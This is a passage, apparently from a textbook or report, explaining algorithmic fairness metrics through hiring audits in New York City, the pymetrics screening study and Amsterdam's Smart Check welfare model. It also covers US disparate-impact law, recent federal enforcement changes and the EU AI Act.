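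When the researchers gave both patients equally urgent symptoms, the disparities shrank but did not disappear. Equality of opportunity applies directly to that version, because two patients with the same need should have the same chance of an appointment. Without symptoms, neither patient had a recorded need on which to compare them.

Models' hiring decisions can also depart from familiar stereotypes. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), which covers 29 models and 177 occupations, reports that models favoured female and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones. An auditor who relied on a word test that found negative associations with Black people would have wrongly expected the models to disfavour Black candidates.

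Even if a model gives two groups the same average score, candidates from one group may be selected more often. Suppose four equally qualified candidates from Group A score 9, 5, 5 and 5, and four from Group B each score 6. Both groups average 6, but if there is only one job and the highest scorer gets it, it goes to someone from Group A. The Chilean study has this limitation because it compared average scores and did not simulate a competition for a limited number of places.

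In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested whether the difference in average scores between groups correlates with the gap in their true positive rates when candidates are selected. They had ten models score résumés and essays, then simulated selecting the highest-scoring candidates. The correlation was 0.70 for essays but −0.02 for résumés, where extreme scores were more common.

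The researchers recommend a measure based on pairs of candidates, one from each group. It is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the first group's candidate higher, minus the share in which it ranks the second group's candidate higher. Its correlation with the selection gap was 0.88 for résumés and 0.89 for essays. But it can also fail. In the example with one job, the candidate from Group B scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so by this measure the model favours Group B. An auditor who knows how many places there are can avoid the problem by simulating the selection and comparing the true positive rates directly.

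## Use of the criteria in audits, law and public services

New York City requires employers to compare how often a hiring tool selects people from each group. Amsterdam tested a welfare model by comparing the share of each group that it wrongly flagged. Neither comparison tests for equality of opportunity, but both require less information about people's true outcomes than that criterion does, and institutions often lack this information.

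### Hiring audits in New York City

Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers in New York City from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the number of people selected by the number who applied. This selection rate is the same measure as the approval rate in the loan example. The auditor then compares each group with the most selected one:

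impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

A tool satisfies demographic parity when every group has an impact ratio of 1. The city requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. In the loan example, Group 2's ratio is 25% ÷ 56% = 0.45. If the lender equalized the true positive rates by withdrawing a quarter of Group 1's approvals, the ratio would rise only to 0.60. A perfect predictor would also satisfy equality of opportunity, and its ratio would be 0.50. A low ratio therefore does not show that a tool violates equality of opportunity.

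The department explains that its calculations follow federal guidelines on employee selection, but selection rates are also more practical because calculating true positive rates would require an auditor to know how many applicants in each group would have done the job well. Hiring has the same problem of selective labels as lending. In the department's worked example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants for the next stage. Nobody will find out how well the 220 rejected applicants, or the selected applicants who don't get the job, would have performed.

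Selection rates are easier to calculate but still unreliable for small groups. In the department's example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American and Alaska Native women, giving them the lowest ratio, 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and selection rate.

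### What a pooled audit can miss

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million job applications that 3.4 million people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, and all went through pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers.

Applicants screened by pymetrics play online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and employers are likely to reject the rest without further review. Because the model is trained to predict resemblance to current staff, its true positive rates, even if an auditor could calculate them, would not show whether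 it was equally good at finding people from different groups who would do the job well.

The researchers applied the federal "four-fifths rule", under which a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants across all positions combined. No group's ratio was below 0.8. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race and correcting for the large number of tests.

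| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Additional recommendations if the group's rate had matched the highest | 11,513 | 29,320 |

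The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, describes 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.

Pooling results across jobs hides disparities when a tool favours a group for some jobs and disfavours it for others. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. The tool recommends 60 of the white applicants for each job, but 80 of the Black applicants for the warehouse job and 30 for the finance job. Over both jobs it recommends 55% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.92, but the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.5.

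The worked example in New York's rule pools data from several employers that use the same tool. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately, as employers should already do under federal guidelines. They also cite research showing that the law has had little effect because employers can decide whether it covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

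The study has no measure of how qualified the applicants were, so it can't show whether well-qualified Black applicants were less likely to be recommended than equally qualified white ones. Adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the researchers expect that they missed some affected positions.

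The company had tried to prevent these disparities. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. The disparities among real applicants may be another case where fairness did not carry over to new people, but Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models.

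Testing each position separately does not measure what happens to one person across many applications. Suppose two employers each recommend 80% of qualified applicants in every group, so both satisfy equality of opportunity. If their errors are independent, 4% of qualified people who apply to both are rejected twice. If both employers use the same model, 20% are rejected twice.

Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were rejected for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, instead found a pattern consistent with independent decisions. Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But if people applied only to the kinds of jobs that similar applicants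 had chosen, they would need 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

### The measure Amsterdam chose

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to identify which applications for welfare benefits needed investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint article by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, reports that officials investigating an application may request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases.

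The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and did not use gender or nationality. It made no final decisions, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the model in the Algorithm Register. One employee checked each flagged application, another investigated it if necessary and a third decided whether to pay the benefit.

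Here, as in crime prediction, the positive target is the bad outcome, so equality of opportunity would require equal false positive rates among people whose applications are in order. The city instead chose to equalize the "false positive share", which divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

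| Measure | Calculation | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

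By the first three measures, the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. By the last, it was harsher on Dutch applicants.

The city's measure is related to the false positive rate by

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants whose papers were in order would therefore still have been about a third more likely than their Dutch counterparts to be investigated needlessly. The false positive share and the false positive rate are closer when few applications in either group need investigation, as was probably true of ordinary applications.

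Amsterdam chose the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly between groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure put too much weight on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to measure, because the city has to investigate only the applications the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, it would need to know how many unflagged applications were in order as well.

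The city did choose equal false positive rates for a different model, which selected addresses for investigation. The model's developers explain on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, that they generally trusted the recorded outcomes and were most concerned about unwarranted investigations.

### Reweighting and the pilot

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. In the first tests, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

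The developers responded by reweighting the training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. This weakened the association between nationality and the target, so the retrained model was less likely to treat features linked to nationality as signs of risk. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had widened, as had the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

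In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the retrained model. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The threshold was probably too low, since more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

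According to the city's own, more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance but may be compatible on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the pilot would be too small to establish a reversal of this size, even if it were real.

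Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Some objections did not depend on error rates, so equalizing those rates would not answer them. In March 2022 an advisory council that included benefit recipients called for the experiment to end, arguing that using an algorithm on all applications was disproportionate when only about 3% were fraudulent.

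Disparities remained after the pilot ended. The city returned to screening by caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in its earlier tests. The decision to end the pilot therefore depended on how the model compared with the caseworkers, but Lighthouse Reports explains that the city could not compare them during the pilot because the model had fully replaced the old process.

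### Group-specific thresholds in American law

American law distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected attribute (disparate treatment) and using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without adequate justification (disparate impact). A lender that adjusts its scores to satisfy equality of opportunity usually sets a separate threshold for each group, which reduces a disparity in results by treating people differently by group.

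In the loan example, the lender could raise Group 2's true positive rate to 80% by approving 375 applicants with a 16% chance of repaying, while still refusing 440 applicants in Group 1 with a 27% chance. Those refused applicants could fairly say that they would have been more likely to get a loan if they had belonged to the other group.

Several US laws restrict the use of different cut-offs for different groups to achieve equality of opportunity. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. When a government body classifies people by race, the US Constitution requires a compelling reason and a narrowly designed policy.

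Discarding a test because of its racial results can count as disparate treatment. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court held that before an employer does this, it needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. An employer can therefore face legal risk whether it leaves a disparity alone or corrects it by race.

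In her 2020 article on measuring algorithmic fairness, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman disputes the common belief that the law forbids every use of race in an algorithm. A developer might use race to decide which other features to count, because the same feature can predict an outcome well in one group and badly in another. Hellman argues that the law does not necessarily prohibit this, and that the greater accuracy would also reduce unfairness.

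Suppose rent payment records predict repayment in Group 2 but not in Group 1. The lender could count them only for Group 2 and still require everyone to have at least a 50% chance of repaying. As before, Group 2's true positive rate would rise to 85%, and nobody would get a loan ahead of a person with a better chance of repaying. Hellman's argument is much stronger for this use of group membership than for separate thresholds, which treat people with the same predicted outcome differently. Using group membership this way is still risky in lending, since the audit of the American loan platform concluded that adding race and gender to its model would break fair lending law.

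A predictor trained under a fairness constraint does not use anyone's group when it makes a decision. But the developer still chooses the predictor partly for its effects on groups, and it is unclear how far courts would accept this.

### Disparate-impact enforcement since 2025

Disparate-impact law uses a different test from equality of opportunity. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) summarizes the traditional procedure for employment cases. Workers first had to show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer could then show that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the workers could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

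Qualifications matter mainly at the second stage, when an employer may offer evidence that its test predicts performance. If lending cases followed the same steps, the rent records could matter at the third stage. With the same 50% threshold, using them would raise Group 2's approval rate from 25% to 35% and its impact ratio from 0.45 to 0.63. The lender would also make more loans that it expects to be worthwhile.

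In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In the title, "equality of opportunity" means judging individuals without regard to group results. This is closer to the formal ideal of careers open to talents than to the criterion of Hardt and colleagues, which requires comparing groups.

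On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, were unconstitutional. The office objected that the guidelines made employers liable for effects alone and pressured them to make decisions based on race. In its view, the law prohibits only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Tests would be presumed relevant to the job, and an employer would need to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. On this reading, a low impact ratio would seldom be enough to challenge a hiring tool.

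Other agencies also moved away from disparate impact. In July the Education Department withdrew its disparate impact rule and will treat school policies that disproportionately harm a group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reports a similar move by the Federal Trade Commission in August. The EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

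The EEOC may also stop collecting some of the data that reveal disparities. It voted to publish a proposal that would end the requirement for employers to report the demographics of their workforce (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), an opinion piece defending the reports, dates the vote to 21 July.

These changes greatly weaken federal enforcement, but they do not repeal the law. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment discrimination statute. Workers can still sue under it themselves, and courts do not have to accept the Justice Department's interpretation. State and local laws also remain. But New York City's audits take their racial and ethnic categories from the federal workforce report and their method from the hiring guidelines.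 If the EEOC abolishes both, the city may have to write its own definitions.

### European Union law

European Union equality law prohibits direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The law sets no numerical limit comparable to the four-fifths rule.

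Separate thresholds are legally risky in Europe too. EU law allows some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but in 1995 the Court of Justice ruled that a public employer could not automatically prefer women over equally qualified men. Two years later it accepted a preference for women that an individual man's circumstances could override. A fixed lower threshold for one group is closer to the automatic preference, because it applies regardless of individual circumstances.

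The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help authorities decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. Developers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

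The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they follow strict safeguards. The American loan platform, by contrast, could only estimate its applicants' race. The Act's permission to use sensitive data does not by itself allow developers to set a different threshold for each ethnic group.

The Act does not name a fairness metric or set a maximum gap. Developers choose which metrics to use to measure potentially discriminatory effects, and must document them. A city with a model like Smart Check could report false positive shares, false positive rates or false discovery rates, and that choice could determine which group appeared worse off.

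The Act's bans on certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems in hiring, credit and public benefits were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Unless that postponement became law before August 2026, the duties now apply.
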